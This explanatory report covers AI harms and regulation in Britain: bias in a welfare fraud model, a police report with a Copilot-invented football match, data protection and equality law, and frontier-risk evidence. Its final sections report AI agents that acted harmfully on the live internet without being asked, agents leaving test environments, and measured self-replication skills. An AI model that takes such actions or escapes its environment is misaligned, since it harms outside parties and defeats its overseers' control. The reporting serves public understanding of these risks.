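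Outsiders had to press for evidence about the model's fairness. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain an internal analysis showing disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the Commons Public Accounts Committee then criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and that the department promised to publish its analysis of bias.

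DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) uses two ratios to compare groups. The first shows how often the model flagged a group's requests, relative to a comparison group. The second shows how often an official then refused the flagged requests. The department treats a refusal as proof that the flag was correct.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged by the model | Flag correct |
|---|---|---|---|
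| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times as often | 1.21 times as often |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are the hardest to defend. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were wrong more often. The ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. The department conceded that for some ages the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect". It flagged people who reported an illness far less often than others. That is somewhat reassuring, but the department warns that a reported illness is not the same as a disability in law.

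The nationality figures raise a more difficult problem, because people disagree about what a fair result would be. For every 100 flags the model raises in 10,000 requests from UK nationals, it raises 227 in 10,000 requests from other nationals. If half the flags in each group were wrong (an invented figure, since the department published only ratios), 50 honest UK nationals and about 113 honest foreign nationals would face extra checks. The groups would be treated equally in the sense that a flag would be as likely to be right for one as for the other, but among honest applicants, foreign nationals would bear more than twice the burden. A model generally cannot make both its flags equally reliable and the burden on honest applicants equal when confirmed fraud is more common in one group's requests. The department argues that such a pattern need not mean a group is more prone to fraud, because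 fraudsters lie about their circumstances. It still decided that the gap warranted retraining the model.

Counting a refusal as a correct flag is also misleading if officials were harsher on some applicants than on others, because their refusals would make the model look accurate about the people they had treated unfairly.

The Department for Work and Pensions could not test for bias by race, sex or legally defined disability because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee the department might have built systems "untestable for discrimination".

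In August 2026 a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), closed its own inquiry. In IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it said classified material had assured it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model, and that EU citizens were at no greater risk of disadvantage. The first assurance does not establish the second. A model that never sees nationality can still flag foreign nationals more often if it uses information that tends to go with nationality, and the department's own ratio of 2.27 shows that something produced a gap. (The ratio covers all foreign nationals, so the figure for EU citizens alone could be lower.)

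Among flagged requests that an official later approved, the median delay was one day. For most people wrongly flagged, that is a small harm, although a day without money for food is not trivial, and the median does not show how long the longest waits were. Someone who is wrongly refused can apply again, and the refusal does not decide the underlying Universal Credit claim.

The model's benefits were also modest. Trendall reports that it directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 refused requests. Fraud in advances fell by far more, but mostly because of other controls. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall's colleagues that this raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate.

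Inaccurate or biased systems may soon affect households' regular Universal Credit income, not just loans against their first payment. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. In October, Ben Spencer MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The department replied that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures by group (*Social Security Benefits*, UK Parliament, 2026).

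### A football match that never happened

In October 2025, West Midlands Police was assessing the risk from a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and someone used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to search for information. The force's report then referred to a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

This error appears to have come too late to cause the decision to keep Maccabi's supporters away. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that on 16 October Birmingham's safety advisory group advised the club to exclude away fans. The invented match appeared in a written report for the group's next meeting, on 24 October. Many accounts still treat the error as the cause, as OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and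 Public Apology* (2026) does in its title.

The error was still harmful. The group's chair had asked for the report so that members could reconsider the ban, and had said the information must be "robust", so they relied on false evidence when they had a chance to change their minds. Copilot may also have done more damage than Cooke's letter suggests. He traced one of eight inaccuracies in the report to it, but in the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), MPs said confidential evidence showed that some key claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. A police letter of 10 October already contained inaccurate claims about Amsterdam. Neither inquiry published enough to show whether any of those came from Copilot, so its influence on the original decision remains uncertain.

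The force had plenty of opportunity to check its claims. The report said that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers, but Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200. It also said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, when the Dutch police knew of one person in a canal, a Maccabi supporter. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's case, with officers accepting material that fitted their existing view of the fans. An AI tool that produces plausible falsehoods is especially dangerous in such a force, but the officers could have verified a football fixture in a minute.

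It took a newspaper, the Dutch police, a parliamentary committee and an inspection with 20 interviews to establish what had happened. As late as 6 January 2026, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force had not used AI. He later wrote to correct himself. Gizmodo's *British police used Microsoft Copilot for faulty report* reports that Microsoft could not reproduce the error. Such errors are often hard to reproduce because the tools can give different answers from one attempt to the next, so an investigator may depend on the user having kept a record.

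The force apologised and suspended its use of Copilot. In August the police complaints watchdog, IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating the conduct of three officers, a member of staff and Guildford, who had by then left. Police Professional's *Former WMP chief constable investigated for gross misconduct* (2026) reports that Guildford is being investigated for alleged gross misconduct.

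Lawyers have put similar inventions before judges. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a housing case, a barrister's written argument cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, and the High Court concluded that she had either used it or included fake citations deliberately. In a second case heard alongside it, a claimant admitted doing his research with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. In litigation, an opponent has good reason to check the references, a safeguard that the Birmingham safety group lacked. Haringey's lawyers searched for the five cases and could not find them.

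### How a small error rate becomes a large harm

Scale is the simplest part of the explanation. At a threshold of 0.85, the police software's overall false match rate was 0.2%. At that rate, 100,000 searches for people outside the database would produce 200 with a false match. A model also repeats the same mistake wherever it is used, while a biased official can mistreat only the people they deal with, and their colleagues may decide differently. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the advances model scored around a million people in one year.

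Public bodies usually answer that a human makes the final decision. This protects people only to the extent that the human can notice the software's mistakes, which is hard in face matching. The software selects a wrong person because he resembles the suspect, and an officer who compares the two pictures sees the same resemblance, so the second check is not independent of the first. An alibi, a phone record or the suspect's apparent age would be better evidence.

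The DWP has designed its process more carefully. Officials do not see the model's score or learn whether the model referred a request, and they receive a random sample of low-risk requests mixed in with the high-risk ones. Because they do not know which requests the model rated high-risk, they have no reason to defer to it. West Midlands Police had no comparable safeguard. Its officers repeated the false information to MPs and the safety group, and some of the report had never passed through the force's intelligence unit.

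People also cannot challenge an error they do not know about. Choudhury found out about his false match only because it led to his arrest, and a claimant whose advance arrives a day late has no obvious way to tell that a model caused the delay. According to Trendall, the department's official record of the advances model omits information in 17 fields on the grounds that it could help fraudsters. That is a fair reason to hide how the model detects fraud, but less clearly a reason not to tell claimants when it is used in their own case. Selman argued that people need this information to exercise their rights.

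### Comparison with the people it replaces

The alternatives to these systems also make mistakes, so this evidence does not show that Britain would be better off without them. In *Report on Accounts*, Gareth Davies (2026), the head of the National Audit Office, reported that official error, meaning mistakes by the DWP, councils and the tax authority, led to £1.1 billion in benefit overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments in 2025–26. A year earlier, the DWP had described the advances model as its only machine-learning model in live service at scale, so AI can hardly explain much of the total. Some errors arose because officials did not use information the department already held, and Davies thought better use of its data could significantly reduce them.

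The advances model also improves on less targeted checks. Flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in the department's random sample, so officials can find the same amount of fraud by checking fewer people. Trendall notes that before the model, every applicant for an advance had to attend a face-to-face meeting. For most honest claimants, a quick automated approval is better than that. Honest claimants whom the model flags are worse off, and they are disproportionately older or foreign.

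No detective could look through 180,000 photographs and put the right person first more than 99.9% of the time. If police did not treat a match as the main ground for arrest, the software could help them clear innocent suspects as well as find guilty ones. But the laboratory's tests could not compare wrongful arrests made with the software to those made by officers working without it, which is the comparison that would settle the matter.

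The known cases are also a poor guide to the total harm. Most came to light because a charity used freedom of information law, journalists obtained a document, or MPs demanded answers. Those methods work best on public bodies and on scandals of national interest. They would rarely uncover a private employer's software that rejected good applicants, because the applicants would hear only that they had not got the job. There are probably many more errors than those on record, though the undiscovered ones may be less serious than Choudhury's arrest, since people are more likely to notice and report the worst errors. Counting cases can also mislead about which organisations are at fault, because a department that tests its model and publishes the results will look worse than one that has never checked.

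## What does the law require of AI systems already in use, and where does it fail?

Britain has no AI statute, but someone wronged by a face-matching system or a fraud model can use data protection law, equality law and, for a few products, safety law. Parliament wrote most of this law before AI was a widespread concern, and it works best for people who know that software played a part and can afford a legal challenge.

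### Accurate records and wrong predictions

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) applies to every organisation, public or private, that decides how and why to use personal data. These organisations must take every reasonable step to keep that data accurate for its purpose, and correct or erase errors without delay. Anyone can ask to see the data an organisation holds about them and demand a correction. If the organisation refuses, they can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) or sue for compensation, including for distress. The ICO can fine a large company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

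In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) of 4 February, Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), described a case that fits this duty well. The tax authority had tried to find child benefit claimants who had left the country for good, but in 63% of the cases concerned, the claimants had not emigrated. Some had come home across the Irish land border, where nobody recorded their return, and others had never boarded their flight. A record that such a person has emigrated is false, and they can insist on a correction, though their payments may have stopped by then.

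The legal duty to keep personal data accurate is harder to apply to predictions. The ICO has long distinguished the accuracy of personal data from the statistical accuracy of a model. If a model scores an honest claimant as a likely fraudster, the score does not legally count as inaccurate data, provided the organisation records it as a prediction and doesn't treat it as a fact. A separate duty of fairness requires a model to be accurate enough for its purpose, but no statute sets a maximum error rate. Under parallel rules, police forces must distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible.

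The duty also covers only information about identifiable living people. One of the best-known AI errors in British policing, the football match that Copilot invented for West Midlands Police, probably did not breach it because the false information was about two clubs.

Even where the duty applies, it can be awkward to carry out. William Malcolm of the ICO told the same hearing that a developer cannot make a trained model delete one person's data, and may have to rely on filters that keep the data out of the model's output. He also said that collecting less data, which the law generally encourages, can make a model more biased.

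### Automated decisions since February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on decisions that a computer makes alone, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes them, together with looser rules on reusing personal data for AI, as the biggest departure from EU data law since Brexit.

Previously, an organisation could not leave a decision with legal or similarly serious effects entirely to a computer unless the person affected had explicitly consented, a contract made it necessary or a law authorised it. An online lender, for example, needed one of those exceptions to automate its refusals. Now it can usually automate them if it tells applicants about the decision and lets them give their side, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO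 consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, described this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter conditions remain for especially sensitive data, such as health records and ethnicity, as Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* explains. The new rules do not apply to decisions made before they took effect, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

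Applicants therefore now have to start any challenge themselves. This matters little when the decision is a loan refusal, which people notice and care about. It matters more when they do not realise that the decision was automated, so the effect of the change depends heavily on how clearly organisations tell them.

These safeguards also apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. An official decides each flagged request for a Universal Credit advance, so a claimant whom the model wrongly flags probably has none of the new rights. The model affects claimants by selecting them for scrutiny, but the rules are about final decisions.

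At the other extreme, an employee who approves everything the software recommends is not meaningfully involved, and having one should not exempt their employer from the rules. How much involvement counts as meaningful is still unsettled. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published on 31 March, was draft guidance for consultation, and the ICO must also write a statutory code.

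### Discrimination, and what Bridges won

The Equality Act 2010 binds employers, service providers and public bodies. It bans direct discrimination, such as rejecting an applicant because she is a woman, and indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Indirect discrimination is usually more relevant to AI. A recruitment tool that marks down gaps in employment would disadvantage many mothers, and the employer would have to show that the rule was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The employer could not defend the rule on the grounds that the developer had given the software no data on applicants' sex.

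Workers take these claims to an employment tribunal and customers to the county court. If the claimant can show facts from which a judge could infer discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. Rejected applicants rarely have such facts, because they would need to know how the tool treated other applicants. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* therefore recommended reversing the burden of proof for victims of algorithmic discrimination. That would help people with good claims, but if an allegation alone were enough, employers would also have to defend many bad ones. Requiring employers to publish their tools' test results by group would give claimants the missing facts with less litigation.

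Money is the other obstacle. Stephenson described an Uber Eats courier who could not log on to work because the app's face check failed to recognise him. She said the check was worse at recognising black faces, and that his only clear route to a remedy was court, which he could not have afforded without the commission's support.

Public bodies are also bound by the public sector equality duty. When they carry out their functions, they must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty concerns process, so an authority can comply and still make a decision that hurts a minority, as long as it properly considered the effect first. People can enforce the duty through judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully.

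The leading AI case is R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. Police cameras had scanned crowds in Cardiff and compared the faces with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a local man who was not on the list, believed they had scanned him twice, once while shopping and once at a protest. He won because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, the force's data protection assessment was deficient as a result, and the force had breached the equality duty.

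The equality ruling is the most useful one for other AI systems. The force had never tried to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had refused to reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges thought this might be understandable, but it did not relieve the police of a duty they could not delegate. Officers checked each match before acting on it, but the court held that this was not enough either, because people also make mistakes about faces. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was.

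Bridges won only a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, with no damages, and the judges thought the intrusion on his own privacy was proportionate to the benefits. South Wales Police rewrote its policy and resumed using the technology. When Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged the Metropolitan Police in 2026, the force won because its rules limited officers' discretion tightly enough. A court can make police write better rules and look for bias, but the Bridges judgment did not set an error rate above which police must stop using the technology.

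### Products that need approval before sale

Medical software is the main example of a stricter system. If a developer intends its product to diagnose or treat patients, the product is a medical device, and the developer must show that it is safe and performs as claimed. For riskier devices, an independent body checks the evidence before sale. Developers must also monitor devices in use and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which can order a device off the market. Patients can report problems to the agency or sue for negligence. They can also claim compensation for a defective product without proving fault, although it is uncertain whether software sold on its own counts as a product for that purpose.

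Medical device law binds the developer and can apply before anyone is hurt, but it has two large gaps. First, manufacturers certify their own lowest-risk devices, which include a good deal of software. Second, because the rules depend on the developer's intended purpose, they generally cover a program sold to find tumours on scans but not a general chatbot that thousands of people ask about a lump.

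In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) of 25 February, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which regulators could block an AI system before deployment. He could name only the conditions on automated decisions, which no regulator checks in advance. She thought AI in general needed something like the medicines regulator, which she said nobody would dream of doing without. Narayan said that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet" than to medicine, and that most regulators assess compliance after release.

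Narayan's analogy works better for a general-purpose model, which has no single use to test, and hers works better for a tool that sorts job applicants or scans faces. Device law already bases approval on a product's stated purpose, regardless of how much of the product is AI.

### What became of the 2020 report on public standards

In February 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an independent body that advises the Prime Minister on ethics in public office, examined whether AI could undermine the Seven Principles of Public Life. It found that AI challenged openness, accountability and objectivity in particular, but that the principles did not need rewriting. The public often could not find out where government used machine learning, and biased data could make a decision look neutral when it wasn't. The committee's chair, Jonathan Evans, said the public needed greater reassurance,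 according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*.

The committee advised against creating an AI regulator, which it thought would inevitably overlap with existing ones. Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”* reported that it wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to become an independent statutory body that would find gaps in regulation and advise everyone else. The committee also recommended impact assessments for public-sector AI, guidance on equality law and rules on disclosure.

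Progress since then has been mixed. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* later reviewed progress on its own recommendations. The EHRC issued guidance on AI in public services in 2022, but ministers never put the centre on a statutory footing, so nobody is responsible for looking for gaps across the whole system. In February 2026, Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government had completed the gap analysis that MPs requested in 2023. He said he had not seen a single review of that kind, and that ministers had looked for gaps harm by harm and found one in online safety.

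In 2021 the government created the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register where an organisation explains what a tool does, what data it uses and how humans oversee it. Ministers announced in February 2024 that departments would have to use it, but the Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records as of January 2025. The register has grown since, but no statute requires an entry and no regulator can fine a department that fails to make one. Police forces and councils take part voluntarily. Officials can leave out sensitive details, as the Department for Work and Pensions did with its advances model. An assistant such as Copilot that staff use informally would probably not appear.

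Peers have twice tried to give the idea legal force. In 2022 the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee recommended a mandatory register of public-sector algorithms, with penalties for bodies that refused to comply. The committee had found that police forces could buy "whatever tools they like" in an opaque market, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*.

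Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, then introduced the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill in September 2024. It would have required public authorities to assess an algorithm's impact before using it, publish a record, keep logs and train the staff who oversaw it. It would also have barred them from buying a system whose supplier prevented proper scrutiny, which would have dealt with the confidentiality problem in Bridges, and given people affected an independent service to settle disputes. Peers debated the Bill in December 2024, but ministers did not support it, and it lapsed at the end of the session.

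### When a court presumes the computer is right

Criminal trials can also rely on evidence produced by software. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its output. The Law Commission thought this requirement served little purpose, and Parliament repealed it.

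In the Post Office scandal, Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, reported shortfalls at branches where no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015 prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, won more than 900 convictions for theft, false accounting or fraud against people who ran or worked in branches. A defendant who suspected a bug had to find evidence of it, but the error logs belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. Seema Misra, whose lawyers repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant.

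The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Appeal judges quashed 39 convictions together in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the others in 2024. The presumption was only part of the cause, because the Post Office also failed to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew, which would have been wrong under any rule of evidence. But the presumption made those failures easier to hide, since the prosecution didn't have to show that the system was reliable until someone else had cast doubt on it.

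In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the rule. It wanted to focus on evidence that software generates and exclude routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings, because proving that every phone is reliable would overload the courts.

The presumption that a computer was working properly suits AI even less than it suited Horizon, a conventional accounting system. An accounting system that reports a false shortfall has malfunctioned, but a face-matching system may name the wrong person while working as designed, because its job is to find similar faces and some innocent people look similar. A jury therefore learns little from hearing that the system worked. It would need to know how often the system is wrong for a person like the defendant, on pictures of that quality.

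### The human rights committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights made the most thorough case for a new law. It began its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral sessions with researchers, campaigners, lawyers, regulators, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the minister. Its report of 14 September 2026 has 233 paragraphs and 20 formal recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

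The Joint Committee on Human Rights attributes much of the problem to opacity. Someone who wants a remedy must first find out that AI affected them, then prove what went wrong inside a system they cannot examine. The Committee was also worried about the scale of the harm and its uneven effect on groups who already face discrimination.

The committee found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. If a council buys software to rank applicants for housing, equality law holds the council responsible for a discriminatory result, even though the developer chose the data, ran the tests and may refuse to reveal either. In Bridges, the court required the police to check for bias anyway. A large force might manage this, perhaps by hiring a laboratory, but a district council or a small employer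 probably couldn't.

Finally, responsibility is split among several regulators. The EHRC, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom all confirmed that they could not refuse approval to a new AI product. A company that plans especially risky uses of personal data may have to consult the ICO first, but Malcolm said his office has "no veto as such".

The committee wants an AI Bill that puts duties on everybody in the supply chain, heavier for riskier systems. Its main proposals, drawn from Rijo's account and from the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), are:

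- Bans. These would cover subliminal techniques, software that infers emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data such as face scans. A public consultation would settle the list.
- Prior approval. Nobody could supply or deploy other systems that pose a high risk to human rights until they had permission.
- Due diligence. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to look for and prevent unacceptable risks, in proportion to their role and the gravity of the harm.
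- Disclosure. Organisations would have to say when they use AI that significantly affects people, and explain what they use it for.
- Automated decisions. Parliament would strengthen the safeguards, and a token human in the process would not count as meaningful involvement.
- A single regulator. An independent statutory body would set codes of practice, take complaints, monitor harms and punish breaches, and could take a system off the market. (Committees with other concerns have proposed different designs.)

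Low-risk uses, such as planning a party or shopping, would face light rules. The committee also wants the bill to give effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain has signed but not ratified. Regulators thought ratifying it would add little to their existing powers.

Although the committee is concerned mainly with discrimination and privacy, it also recommends prohibiting very powerful AI, including superintelligence, that risks "widespread and very serious harm, including the capacity to evade effective human control". Some of the people most worried about extinction propose the same remedy.

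Some proposals need more work. A carelessly drafted ban on inferring emotions could stop a tool that detects distress in patients who cannot speak. The EU's AI Act limits its ban to workplaces and education, with exceptions for medicine and safety. Prior approval would be slow and expensive unless the law defined "high risk" narrowly. The due diligence and disclosure duties look easier to defend, because due diligence would give responsibility to the developer who has the information, and disclosure would let people know they have something to challenge.

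The government missed its deadline of 14 November 2026 to reply. Three days later, campaigners and academics wrote to Andy Burnham to complain. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, argues that the silence may reflect a wider neglect of human rights in AI policy. The signatories endorsed the committee's main ideas but went further, demanding that the bill contain no exemptions that weaken protection. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline had passed "with no commitments".

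### How Parliament dealt with sexualised deepfakes

Parliament has moved faster when it could identify a specific harm. Making a fake indecent photograph of a child has been a crime since the 1990s. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share an intimate deepfake (a realistic fake image or video) of an adult without their consent, but creating one was still legal. In 2024 Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to close that gap. Her bill did not become law, but ministers accepted the principle, and Parliament added offences of creating or requesting such images to the Data (Use and Access) Act, which received royal assent in June 2025.

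Around the new year, while ministers had still not brought those offences into force, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok generated the images, often in public replies. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to bring the creation offence into force. It took effect in early February. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the human rights committee that the regulator was investigating, among other things, whether X had taken proper account of people's privacy.

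The affair also exposed a gap in the rules for developers. The Online Safety Act covers platforms where users share content, search services and pornography sites. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, where people posted the pictures, but a chatbot that produces the same picture in a private conversation may fall outside the Act. Narayan said in February that the government was seeking powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring such chatbots under the Act, and would make model developers criminally liable for their models' ability to create child sexual abuse material. Ministers also promised to ban "nudification" apps, which are designed to make fake nudes, but that ban might not cover a general chatbot.

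Legislating for one harm at a time has advantages because the offence is clear, the police can enforce it, and few people will defend the conduct. But this approach depends on the harm being visible and shocking. The women in the Grok pictures could see what had been done to them, and so could MPs. People rejected by a recruitment tool have no such visible evidence to show anyone. Lord Clement-Jones's bill might have helped people in a similar position with public bodies, but it lapsed.

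### The case against a new law

The strongest evidence against a new AI law came from the regulators. Malcolm said the ICO had the powers it needed wherever a harm involved personal data, and it was gaining more. Under the 2025 Act it can compel witnesses and make a company pay for an outside technical report on its system. Stephenson said that on bias the EHRC lacked capacity more than powers. The commission's budget was £17.1 million in 2012, which was then the minimum it needed to do its job, and has been frozen since, apart from a small increase due in 2026–27. The budget is about a quarter of what the AI Security Institute receives. She thought the government should first fund existing regulators properly and help them work together.

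Narayan argued for consistency. An employer who discriminates breaks the same law whether he uses AI, a spreadsheet or his own prejudice, and a special AI statute would invite disputes over which he had used. It could also duplicate existing duties. A bank that uses AI to assess loans already answers to financial, data protection and equality regulators. A single AI regulator would be one more, and would compete with them for a small pool of specialists. (Breeze said Ofcom had about 60 AI and machine learning experts.) If ministers did create a co-ordinating body, he wanted it to delegate to Ofcom where Ofcom had the expertise.

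Businesses would bear some of the cost too. Even new guidance has a small cost, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) has an annex on what organisations will spend just reading its update on automated decisions. Ministers have been trying to reduce such burdens. Their Regulating for Growth Bill, as described in Glitch's *AI: Regulating For Rights*, would strengthen regulators' duty to promote growth. Glitch, a charity that campaigns against online abuse, objects that this puts growth ahead of preventing harm.

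These are good arguments against writing a second Equality Act for AI. They are much weaker against new duties for developers, because there is little existing law to duplicate outside medicine and a few other fields. Malcolm accepted that there were open questions about how to regulate foundation models. Breeze said that Ofcom had no power over legal misinformation that did not harm children, and he knew of no British body that did. Giving regulators more money would also not require anyone to tell a rejected applicant that software had scored her.

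But the police's face-matching software shows that a statute may not be enough. Since Bridges in 2020, forces have had a clear legal duty to find out whether their face matching is biased. They kept searching the national database with Cognitec's software for years before the Home Office published a test, and the ICO, which had the power to demand answers, did not know there was a problem.

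## What evidence is there of severe risk from the most advanced AI?

Severe risk from frontier AI is harder to study than bias in police face matching, partly because the worst outcomes have never happened. Scientists could measure the bias because they knew the right answer to every search. People who warn about severe risk usually make three claims: that the models have dangerous capabilities, that they sometimes act against instructions, and that this could end in catastrophe. The evidence for the first claim comes mostly from tests, and for the second mostly from incidents, several of them in 2026. The third rests largely on argument. A person can accept the first two and doubt the third, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, does.

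### What AISI has measured

AISI rates hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can finish without help, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that AISI first found this length doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. If a model can manage a one-hour task today, doubling every eight months would raise that to just under three hours in a year, while doubling every five months would raise it to more than five.

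In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found it substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). In one exercise, the model had to take over a simulated company network in a 32-step attack that AISI thought would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no defenders, so the result is stronger evidence of risk to small, badly protected organisations than to a bank. Ministers still thought it serious enough to warn companies. In *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that models were becoming able to find and exploit software weaknesses, work that once needed rare expertise.

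AISI's fullest public figures on biology are in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which compared models with scientists with PhDs. Models first matched the scientists on open-ended questions in 2024, and a year later the best of them beat the scientists' score by up to 60%. They were also up to 90% better than the scientists at working out why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong. These figures are a year old and probably understate what models can do now. But they measure the quality of advice, and making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. It is much less clear how far good advice makes up for a lack of these.

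To assess the risk of losing control of AI, AISI tests models for skills they would need to escape, such as copying themselves to other computers. In simplified tests, their success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. AISI thought models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying without being prompted. Its view of what models can do may still hold. The lack of evidence of unprompted attempts is less reassuring after the summer of 2026, when agents left their test environments without anyone telling them to, although leaving a test environment is easier than surviving outside it.

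### The attacks of November 2026

Cyberattacks are the severe risk with the best evidence of harm already done. A surge in AI-assisted attacks raised the number reported to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November to more than six times the monthly average for the previous six months. The NCSC said the attacks were of familiar kinds but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

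An attack in late November forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Andy Burnham told MPs that AI tools had enabled it, but he was inferring this from the attack's speed and nature while investigations continued, according to Self's *Burnham* (2026). The department's claimants therefore have reason to care about both kinds of risk, since a biased fraud model or an attacker with a good enough AI system can delay their money. The NCSC has also told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

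These attacks are a present harm, but they depend on the models' capabilities, and developers can only delay the spread of those capabilities by restricting their best systems. The AI Security Institute compared leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. On cyber tasks, the open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the shorter gap held for Mythos Preview, criminals would have had a free equivalent at some point between August and November 2026. That fits the timing of the attacks, though Mythos was so far ahead of its predecessors that open models may have needed longer to catch up.

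### Agents that acted without permission

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers from the institute's research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had given AI agents a cyber security challenge and run it 122 times across several models. In ten runs, an agent took harmful action against real people and organisations on the live internet without being asked to. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI changed its testing procedures afterwards, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

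Ten runs in 122 is 8%, which is high for behaviour of this kind. But all the runs used a single hacking challenge, and AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often an office assistant built on the same models would misbehave. Still, the problem is not confined to one company, and AISI's specialists did not foresee it.

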